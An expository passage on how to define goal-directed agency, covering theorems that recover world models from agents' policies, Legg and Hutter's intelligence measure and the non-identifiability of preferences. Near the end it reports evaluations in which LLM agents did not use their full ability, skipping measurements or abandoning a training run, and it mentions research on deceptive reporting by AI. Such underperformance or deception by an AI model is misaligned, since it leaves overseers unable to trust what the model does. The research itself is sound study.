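The two kinds of definition could still apply to nearly the same systems. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* calls a system behaviourally goal-directed if goals predict what it does, and mechanistically goal-directed if we can find a goal and a process that pursues it inside the system. It compares this distinction to the one between two kinds of simple computing machine: nondeterministic machines, which can have several possible next states for the same input, and deterministic machines, which have exactly one. Any nondeterministic machine with $k$ states has a deterministic equivalent, which may need up to $2^k$ states. A machine can therefore be deterministic inside even though the nondeterministic description of its behaviour is far shorter.

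The post conjectures that under suitable conditions, such as complicated goals and varied environments, behaviourally goal-directed systems will also be mechanistically goal-directed. The researcher Scott Garrabrant had asked a similar question in 2019, whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. This is now known as the agent structure problem.

Garrabrant didn't think that a giant look-up table refuted the conjecture, because finding a table that behaves like an agent may require a search by something built like one. He therefore allowed the agent-like architecture to be in the program, in its history, or in whatever process brought the program to our attention. A *Sphex* wasp that rigidly repeats a routine may not plan, but the routine became common through natural selection among many wasps. Allowing for history makes the conjecture more plausible but less useful for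 working out what is inside a particular wasp.

John Wentworth gave a stricter version in 2022. He wanted a proof that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. Each should be a distinct module that exchanges only limited information with everything else. Showing that a system behaves as if it had these modules would not count.

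Commenters suggested counterexamples, such as a virus that might steer a whole population into coughing without having a model of anything. Another commenter replied that a virus that never changes isn't robust, because people develop immunity and invent vaccines. A virus that does change relies on evolution, and it is unclear whether evolution has a world model.

Another commenter described a program that mixes modelling with planning. It keeps a plan, repeatedly draws a few possible models of the world that fit the evidence, improves the plan in the light of those models and then discards them. In the long run it should reach the same plan as a program with a tidy world model, but we would never find its overall picture of the world anywhere in its memory. (It would generally need more computation, so perhaps the most efficient programs are tidier.)

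In 2024 Alex Altair and colleagues sketched what a theorem might look like. They imagined running every policy $\pi$ in a large class of environments for a time $t$ and keeping only those that perform well and have a short description:

$$\{\pi : \mathrm{perf}(\pi, t) \ge r \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{len}(\pi) \le n\}$$

The hope is that as we run the policies for longer and demand better performance, the ones that remain will have more of an agent's structure. The environments have to be varied, or a trivial policy will pass. Following the left-hand wall, for example, solves any maze without loops. The limit on the length of a policy's description rules out look-up tables, which need a row for every possible history, but if the limit is too low, it rules out every policy that performs well.

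Altair and colleagues didn't call their idea a conjecture because they hadn't yet defined how much agent structure a policy has. They said a disproof would be just as exciting. If someone proves the idea, the two kinds of definition will classify compact, versatile and very capable systems the same way. They could still classify thermostats differently, which are compact but not versatile, and Block's machine, which is far from compact.

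### Recovering a world model from choices

One part of this problem has a partial solution. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that anyone who knows the policy of a sufficiently general agent can use it to work out how the agent's environment behaves. They made these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
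- The probabilities that govern the environment never change.
- The agent always knows which state it is in, and has at least two actions to choose from.
- We can give the agent different goals, and it chooses its actions without randomness.
- For every goal with up to $n$ successive sub-goals, where $n$ is more than 1, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

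The last condition also covers goals that offer a choice between several such sequences. Let $P$ be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Then the policy alone determines an estimate $\hat P$ with

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by making the agent bet. Take the mouse on ice, whose steps go the way it intends with probability 0.75, and suppose it can follow complicated instructions. We tell it to squeak or stamp, and then to make 100 attempts to step right from the same square. It achieves its goal if it squeaked and at most $k$ attempts succeed, or if it stamped and more than $k$ succeed. A perfect mouse will stamp when $k$ is 74 and squeak when $k$ is 75. By varying $k$ until the mouse changes its bet, we learn that about 75 in 100 attempts succeed.

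Each attempt counts as two sub-goals, getting into position and then succeeding or failing. The opening move adds one more, so $n$ is 201. If the mouse achieves at least 90% of the best possible chance, the formula guarantees an error of less than 0.05. With 10,000 attempts, the error is less than 0.005.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on artificial agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents trained on more data could achieve longer goals, and the average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the last assumption.

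They also proved that the result doesn't extend to agents that are competent only at goals about the very next step. Nobody can recover even part of the environment's probabilities from such an agent's policy. A 1970 theorem is supposed to show that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it, but Wentworth pointed out that its standard for a model is so weak that a regulator that always does the same thing can qualify.

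### Where the world model is

Richens and colleagues say they proved only that the agent's policy encodes a world model. The theorem doesn't show that the agent contains a separate model or uses one to plan. Their method needs only the policy, so we could replace the mouse with a table that lists its move for every history and goal, and recover exactly the same model. The table wouldn't contain the number 0.75, only a great many rows such as one with "stamp" for 74 and another with "squeak" for 75.

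So the theorem gives us a world model only in a loose sense. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is ambiguous, and that even a policy can count as containing an implicit world model. This may be enough for Dovetail's list, which allows the parts to be mixed together, but it isn't enough for Wentworth, who asked for a distinct module.

An agent can also know more than its choices reveal. Richens and colleagues admit that the method may fail to recover what an agent knows if the agent has an accurate model but plans badly. Researchers who study its internal activity may succeed. This is a good reason to study a system's internal activity when the aim is to learn what it knows, and not just what it will do.

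Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. The result still holds for agents that choose partly at random, provided $\delta$ is less than one half. Otherwise an agent could toss a coin for every bet, and we would learn nothing from its choices. The result also holds for agents that can't see exactly which state they are in.

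Cifuentes also found simpler bets for agents that don't randomise. Suppose the mouse must choose between slipping on its next attempt and succeeding on the next five. Slipping has a probability of 0.25 and five successes have a probability of $0.75^5 \approx 0.24$, so the mouse should choose to slip. Four successes have a probability of about 0.32, so it should choose those over slipping. These two choices show that the chance of slipping is between 0.245 and 0.276. With such bets, the error shrinks in proportion to $(\log n)/n$, faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

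Cifuentes calls the result for agents with limited sight somewhat counterintuitive. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. In the proof, the best policy after the opening bet is to wander at random. Because there is no deadline, the agent can achieve its goal this way without ever noticing. The only skill it needs is betting correctly at the start. If the goals were about the agent's observations instead of the real states, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world at all.

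What an agent must know therefore depends on which goals we test it on. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) makes this dependence explicit, and assumes only that the agent does well on average over a set of bets. Nayebi also proved a result about memory. Suppose our mouse sees somebody hide cheese on the left or on the right, and then looks at a scene that is the same in both cases. It has to bet on whether it will find cheese on the left, which has probability 0.9 in one case and 0.1 in the other. If its memory is the same in both cases, it must bet the same way in both, and its average success rate will be at least 44% below the best achievable. A mouse that does better must remember something that distinguishes the two cases.

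This constrains the memory but doesn't tell us what it looks like inside. Nayebi uses "memory" to mean any summary of the past on which the policy depends. When a set of tasks falls into separate blocks, the memory has to preserve the distinctions that matter for each block. Nayebi calls this "informational modularity", and it doesn't require a separate physical module for each block. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) takes a similar approach to agents that see only their own history, without an explicit task label. Any information about the world must then be in the agent's memory.

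An agent with only one goal reveals much less. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, considered agents that choose the best action in each state for a single reward. If there are $n$ states and $m$ actions, there are $m^n$ such policies. They proved that if we start out knowing nothing about the environment, each policy is equally likely to be the best one. Learning which one is best therefore gives us exactly

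$$\log_2 m^n = n \log_2 m$$

bits of information about the environment. With three states and two actions, that is three bits, enough to rule out seven-eighths of the possible environments.

For an environment as large as the one in Richens and colleagues' experiment, with 20 states and five actions, the best policy for one reward gives us about 46 bits of information, while a full description of the environment needs 1,900 separate probabilities. Harwood and colleagues don't say what form the information takes inside the agent. Many things that the behavioural definition counts as agents, such as a slime mould looking for food, are useful to model with one goal or a few, so we can infer very little from these theorems about what must be inside them.

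## Effectiveness as a separate question

The behavioural definition does not require an agent to be effective, whereas the theorems about world models cover only agents that succeed almost as often as possible. Someone who has just learned chess may lose every game for a year, but by assuming that she is trying to win, we can still predict that she will take an undefended queen and move her king out of check.

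### The fox and the padlock

Suppose a fox visits two farms on alternate nights. At each, it pushes at the henhouse door and, if the door stays shut, digs beside it. At the first farm, the latch fails on 90% of its visits and the fox eats. At the second, the farmer has laid concrete and fitted a padlock, so the fox never eats. The fox has the same policy at both farms, and "it is after the hens" predicts what it does at each.

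The fox can also fail because an injured paw makes it dig too slowly to get in before dawn, though we can still predict where it will dig. So an agent's effectiveness depends on its surroundings and what it has to work with, as well as its policy. To measure the policy alone, we would have to test it in many different surroundings.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Shane Legg, who later helped to devise the test with the triangle in the maze, and Marcus Hutter proposed such a figure. Legg and Hutter, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, point out that tests designed for people are no use for a monkey or a new learning program. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they compared definitions of intelligence by psychologists and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for the intelligence of a policy $\pi$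 is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate. Each environment $\mu$ sends the agent observations and rewards, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the policy's expected total reward there, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment, so simple environments count for more.

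If there were only three environments, of 3, 5 and 10 bits, a specialist that got full reward in the 10-bit environment and nothing elsewhere would score $2^{-10}$, or about 0.001. A generalist that got rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 would score about 0.078, or about 80 times as much. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 but could do nothing else, so it would score close to zero.

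Legg and Hutter justified the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. It is open to doubt because $K$ depends on the programming language, and the environments we care about may not be the simple ones.

The measure can't replace a definition of agency, whatever weights it uses. Its informal version refers to "an agent" without defining the term. The formula doesn't define it either, because it gives every policy a score, and no score separates agents from non-agents. Even a stone that never moves scores above zero, because some environments reward doing nothing.

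The goals in the formula also come from the environments, so a low score doesn't show that an agent has no goals. A brilliant burglar who ignored the rewards on offer and stole paintings instead would score badly despite having a goal.

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, like the behavioural definition of agency, does not specify an internal mechanism. They treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and memory, and leave open which capacities produce it. Their only qualification is that speed matters, because a system that tries a vast number of solutions may eventually solve a hard problem without much intelligence.

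Philosophers have similarly separated intelligence from the content of goals. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrow version of Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an artificial agent's final goals and its level of intelligence are independent. That thesis is about which goals an agent has, and it does not settle whether a very ineffective system has any goal at all.

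### A robot that shoots at blue

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a robot with a camera and a laser. The robot rolls forward, sweeps its camera across the scene and fires at any area where the amount of blue passes a threshold. Anyone watching would think it was trying to rid the world of blue things.

Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object. The robot shoots the hologram every time it comes in and never touches the projector. Next he fits the robot with a lens that inverts colours, so that yellow things look blue. The robot doesn't resist the lens or correct for it, and starts shooting yellow things. Even if we added a human-level mind that understood holograms but had no control over the program, the laser would keep firing at them. Alexander concludes that the robot never had the goal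 of destroying blue things. Its builders may have had that goal, but the robot only executes its program.

He is right about this robot, but its failure alone doesn't show it, since the fox at the padlocked henhouse also fails every night. The rule "it fires at whatever looks blue to its camera" is about as short as "it destroys blue things" and also predicts what happens with the hologram and the lens. On the *comparative* reading, then, the robot, like the clockwork beetle, is not an agent. We have no equally short rule that predicts how the fox will go from pushing to digging to trying the back wall.

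A commenter on the essay described a second robot with the same behaviour. It represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and prefers worlds with fewer blue cells. The behavioural definition has to treat the two robots alike. We can keep the goal model by adding that the robot believes every shot works, however many have failed, but then the model is longer than the camera rule and predicts nothing more. Another suggestion was that the robot wants to *see* less blue. In that case it should disable its own camera if it can, and Alexander's robot wouldn't.

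The forum post *Reducing Agents* warns against continuing to attribute a goal to a system by blaming every failure on stupidity. It extends the argument to a robot that plays Connect 4, a game in which players drop discs into a grid to line up four. The robot has won 37 games in a row, and its code explicitly searches for the best move. But if somebody covers the top of the grid for a few seconds, the robot releases its disc without detecting that it has made no move. The post concludes that this robot has no goal of winning either, since any goal-based model simpler than its code will be wrong in some situation.

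That standard is too strict, because any description simpler than the code will be wrong somewhere, whether or not it mentions goals. "It is trying to win and thinks its disc went in" predicts the robot's play quite well, even after the interference. The goal model is also compatible with the code, since the code looks for winning moves.

A better way to tell a goal from a reflex is to offer the system another route to the same result. *Reducing Agents* quotes Alexander's example of a dieter with a cookie on the table. The dieter feels an urge to eat it, but would feel no urge to press a button that sent a cookie from the shop straight to their stomach. So the urge is a response to the cookie on the table, and describing the dieter as wanting to get cookies eaten leads to the wrong prediction about the button. The test is fair only if the system can notice and take the new route.

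### Failing at the rate of chance

As a system gets worse at pursuing a goal, its behaviour becomes weaker evidence that it has the goal. Take the mouse that chooses between going towards some cheese and going away from it. If it wants the cheese and we know how reliable it is, each choice raises the log odds that it wants the cheese, rather than being equally likely to go either way, by the mouse's MEG score on average. Going from even odds to 100 to 1 requires a total increase of $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. That takes about 7 choices if the mouse is always right, 24 if it is right 80% of the time, and 230 if it is right 60% of the time. At 50%, each choice adds zero, so we can't learn from its choices whether it wants the cheese.

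The thermostat with the undersized furnace still provides evidence of a goal, because it turns the furnace on at the right times. That evidence disappears only if the policy does no better than chance at achieving the goal in any circumstances.

A mouse like that might still have a detailed plan in its head for getting cheese. Under the behavioural definition it doesn't have the goal, and anyone who finds this unacceptable has a reason to prefer a structural definition. The result also depends on where we draw the boundary of the box. If a patient is permanently and completely paralysed, no goal model predicts anything that crosses her skin. But if we draw the box around her brain, the signals her brain sends towards her muscles may still fit a goal very well, as the signals of a thermostat with cut wires do.

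Success at the rate of chance is no evidence either. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to announce that it will trade on inside information, and another to decide whether to announce that it will admit this. The two tosses are independent, but one time in four they produce what looks like a plan to trade and keep quiet about it. Shkolnikov checks whether a system prefers false reports more strongly when they would protect a gain than when they wouldn't. The program will fail this check however often we repeat it.

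### Three ways to explain one policy

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese is not behaving randomly, so we learn a lot from its behaviour. But we could say either that it avoids cheese very skilfully or that it wants cheese and gets every decision exactly wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that any policy can be interpreted in both of these ways.

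An agent can be divided into two parts. A *reward function* $R$ scores each action in each situation, and a *planner* $p$ turns any reward function into a policy. All the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes are in the planner. An observer who already knows the whole policy $\pi$ looks for a pair such that $p(R) = \pi$.

Suppose that a fox raids the henhouse when the yard is quiet and leaves when there is a dog. Let $R_\pi$ be the trivial utility function for this policy, with one point for doing what the policy does and none for anything else. At least three pairs then produce the policy:

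| | What the fox wants | How it chooses | Quiet yard | Dog in the yard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | $R_\pi$: one point for each thing it in fact does | Takes the action with the highest score | Raids | Leaves |
| Anti-rational | $-R_\pi$: minus one point for each of those things | Takes the action with the lowest score | Raids | Leaves |
| Indifferent | Nothing: every action scores 0 | Follows the rule "raid unless there is a dog" | Raids | Leaves |

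The three pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching the fox for longer won't help us choose between them. Other pairs fit as well, because for any reward function, some planner ignores it and produces $\pi$ anyway. When we explained the fox's behaviour with different combinations of goals and beliefs, we assumed that it acted sensibly on both. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption.

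They were writing about AI systems that learn what people want by watching them. A system that settles on the anti-rational pair will act to give people the opposite of what they want. They use an earlier theorem to show that if nothing is known about the planner, then whatever such a system does will be at least half as bad as the worst possible choice under some reward function.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

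The natural response is to choose the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by program length $K$, as Legg and Hutter did, and argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can get the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. Anyone who has the policy can build each pair in the table with a few more lines of code. For the indifferent planner $p_\pi$, for example,
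$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c$$
for every pair $(p,R)$ that fits, where $c$ is small in any reasonable programming language.
3. A sensible account of a person has to specify which of their actions are mistakes, and how large the mistakes are. The policy doesn't contain that information, so the sensible account is longer.

The first two steps are fairly secure, but the third is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to settle how much of each bid came from the digits and how much from liking chocolate. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument.

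Reversing the signs of both the reward function and the planner adds only a few bits to the description. Even if we found the sensible account of a person's behaviour, it would therefore be hardly any simpler than one in which the person wants the exact opposite and consistently acts against those wants. Adding a penalty for slow programs doesn't solve the problem, and Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would either.

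This result affects the *comparative* reading of the behavioural definition. The indifferent fox with its fixed rule is a device model, so under that reading we have to choose between it and the rational fox. Orseau and colleagues met the same difficulty when they let every program count as a device. We can solve it here as they did, by comparing goal models only with devices that don't plan.

The anti-rational fox has a goal too, so excluding it takes a different assumption, that what a system does tends to serve its goals. Dennett assumed this when he started from perfect rationality and revised downwards. So effectiveness isn't completely separate from having a goal. A player can lose every game while trying to win, but not if she finds the worst move every time. That takes skill, so she is better described as trying to lose.

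### Adding assumptions or looking inside

Despite their result, Armstrong and Mindermann still hoped that a few assumptions about the planner and the reward function, together with enough data, would make it possible to infer the rest. The most common assumption is *noisy rationality*, under which an agent makes random mistakes but is more likely to choose an option the better it is. This rules out the anti-rational and indifferent foxes. However, people also repeat the same mistakes, and a model that allows only for random mistakes will treat a repeated one as a preference. For example, it will infer that a man who leaves his umbrella at home every wet morning likes getting soaked.

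Other researchers include specific human weaknesses in their models, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and estimate these together with the preferences. Another method starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit what the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann think we rely on such assumptions in everyday life, because we often agree about when someone has made a mistake and could not have learned this from observation alone.

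Information about mechanism can also help. In another example, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a hand that only four tens could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. Perhaps she wants his money and expects to win because the cards make four tens unlikely. Or perhaps she wants Bob's affection, hopes to flatter him by letting him win, and expects to lose because he seems so confident. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand.

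If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. But this works only if a variable with a name like "card estimate" actually tracks the cards, and brains don't have named variables.

Armstrong and Mindermann add that in practice we could learn what a human Alice wanted by watching her play other hands, such as one in which she already knew what Bob held. We would still have to assume that she wasn't anti-rational. So looking inside an agent, as Ngo recommended, gives us more evidence, but we need assumptions to interpret that evidence too.

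### Is the model doing its best?

An AI system that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or may have it and not use it. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) argue that benchmarks for AI agents mix up agency and intelligence, since they mostly measure things like how many tasks the agents complete. They propose to measure agency by how rigid a system's preferences are, how far it works without supervision, and how persistently it pursues a goal. But they count adapting one's strategy after a setback as part of persistence, so a system that can't think of another strategy will look as if it has given up. To tell whether it has, we need to know what it could have done.

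Tom Everitt, Cristina Gârbacea and colleagues tried to find this out in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. Their score is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

where $R_\pi$ is the model's result, $R_{\pi_0}$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_{\pi_c^*}$ is the best result that something with the model's abilities could get.

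In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the blocks it is given. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure it as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10%. When there are three blocks to choose from, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the best two make one of 16.25. If the model measures well enough to average 16.2 but its towers average 15.9, its score is $(15.9 - 15)/(16.2 - 15) = 0.75$.

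The other three tasks involve dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height:

- The model knows the heights and only has to name the best division.
- It also has to build the towers, while 20% of its actions change at random and an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia sometimes interrupts it.
- It has to do all this without knowing the heights, so it has to measure the blocks first.

Everitt and colleagues also tested each model on the separate parts of each task, such as measuring one block, to estimate what the model could do. They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and part, using three, four and five blocks.

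Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

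The shortfall was small for the best models. In a forum comment headed *GDM paper*, Thomas Kwa put Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, and concluded that the test was already too easy to show whether later models are more goal-directed. He also noted that the method works only for tasks that divide neatly into parts. If a model is as careless when measuring is its only task as when measuring is part of a larger one, the test underestimates its ability and so gives it too high a score, a weakness Everitt and colleagues partly acknowledge.

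The score measures only how much of its ability a model devotes to the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early might be pursuing those goals very well, so a low score doesn't make it less of an agent.

Later tests on newer models leave a similar ambiguity. In *InnovatorBench* (2025), which sets AI agents research tasks, one agent stopped a training run that needed about 10 hours, although it had information that roughly 21 hours remained. It stopped the run to look for a more efficient method, and its result suffered. *InnovatorBench* classes this as impatience, but an agent doing its best with poor judgement might have done the same.

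Arghal and colleagues tried to separate the explanations in their experiments with GPT-OSS-20B, the model that took inefficient routes to collect useless keys. It made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded in all 100 runs. This suggests that the mistakes came mostly from the difficulty of the task.

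They then trained small classifiers to recover, from the model's internal activity, where it represented itself and the goal on the grid. The recovered maps were only roughly accurate, and the model's moves broadly matched them. So a move in the wrong direction may be a sensible step towards where the model represents the goal. As with the thermostat and the stuck valve, we can sometimes still attribute the goal to the system and explain the failure by a fault elsewhere.

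### Goals apart from the means to achieve them

In 2024 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas drew up a list of the places where a fault could be. They expect an agent to have four things:

- goals
- awareness of its situation
- the capacity to plan
- the capacity to carry out its plans, such as tools, money or staff

In a human being, goals, awareness of the situation, planning and the ability to act are hard to separate. But they can also come from different sources, and what Cotton-Barratt and Douglas call scaffolding then passes information between them. Someone who asks a coach for advice supplies the goal, describes the situation and does the work, and the coach supplies only the planning. A doctor who examines a patient and prescribes treatment for the patient to carry out at home supplies awareness as well. An employee who builds a website to a brief supplies some planning and most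 of the work without knowing why the employer wants the site. When a doctor treats a patient in a coma according to the patient's wishes, the patient supplies only the goal.

An agent can be ineffective because it is weak in any of the last three, and each weakness needs a different fix. The fox with the injured paw lacks the means, the robot with a poor map lacks awareness, and a chess beginner mostly lacks planning. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas were more interested in systems that plan well but have no goals of their own. Google Maps already plans journeys this way, but they thought it might be hard to build a system that plans equally well for any purpose without it acquiring goals that distort its advice.

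We have to put a box around one of these parts before the behavioural definition can apply to it. The patient in a coma does nothing, so no goal model predicts anything about the patient alone. If the box includes the doctor, "they are trying to give the patient the treatment she asked for" predicts their behaviour well. A route planner is a borderline case, like the thermostat. "It wants to get me wherever I say" predicts its directions, but so does "it displays the fastest route", which also predicts that it won't do anything to stop the driver from going home instead.

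Chess players can differ greatly in ability while having the same goal. "It is trying to win" is a good first prediction for every player in the table below, including the beginner who always loses. It would be a bad prediction for a grandmaster who was letting her young daughter win, even though the grandmaster's mechanism and ability would be unchanged.

| Player | How it finds a move | How well it plays | What else we need to know to predict its moves |
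|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | Looks for checks and captures, one move ahead | Loses to almost any club player | Which threats she overlooks |
| The same beginner with a grandmaster whispering to her | Plays whatever the grandmaster tells her | Like a grandmaster | Whether the grandmaster is being honest |
| Grandmaster | Recognises familiar patterns and calculates a few lines a long way ahead | Beats nearly everyone | What a very strong player would notice |
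| Deep Blue | Searched millions of positions a second | Beat the world champion in 1997 | Which moves a deep search would favour |
| Neural network that doesn't search | Goes straight from the position to a move | Can beat most people | Which long combinations it misses |
| Complete look-up table | Reads off a best move for every position | Perfectly, but nobody could build it | What perfect play is |
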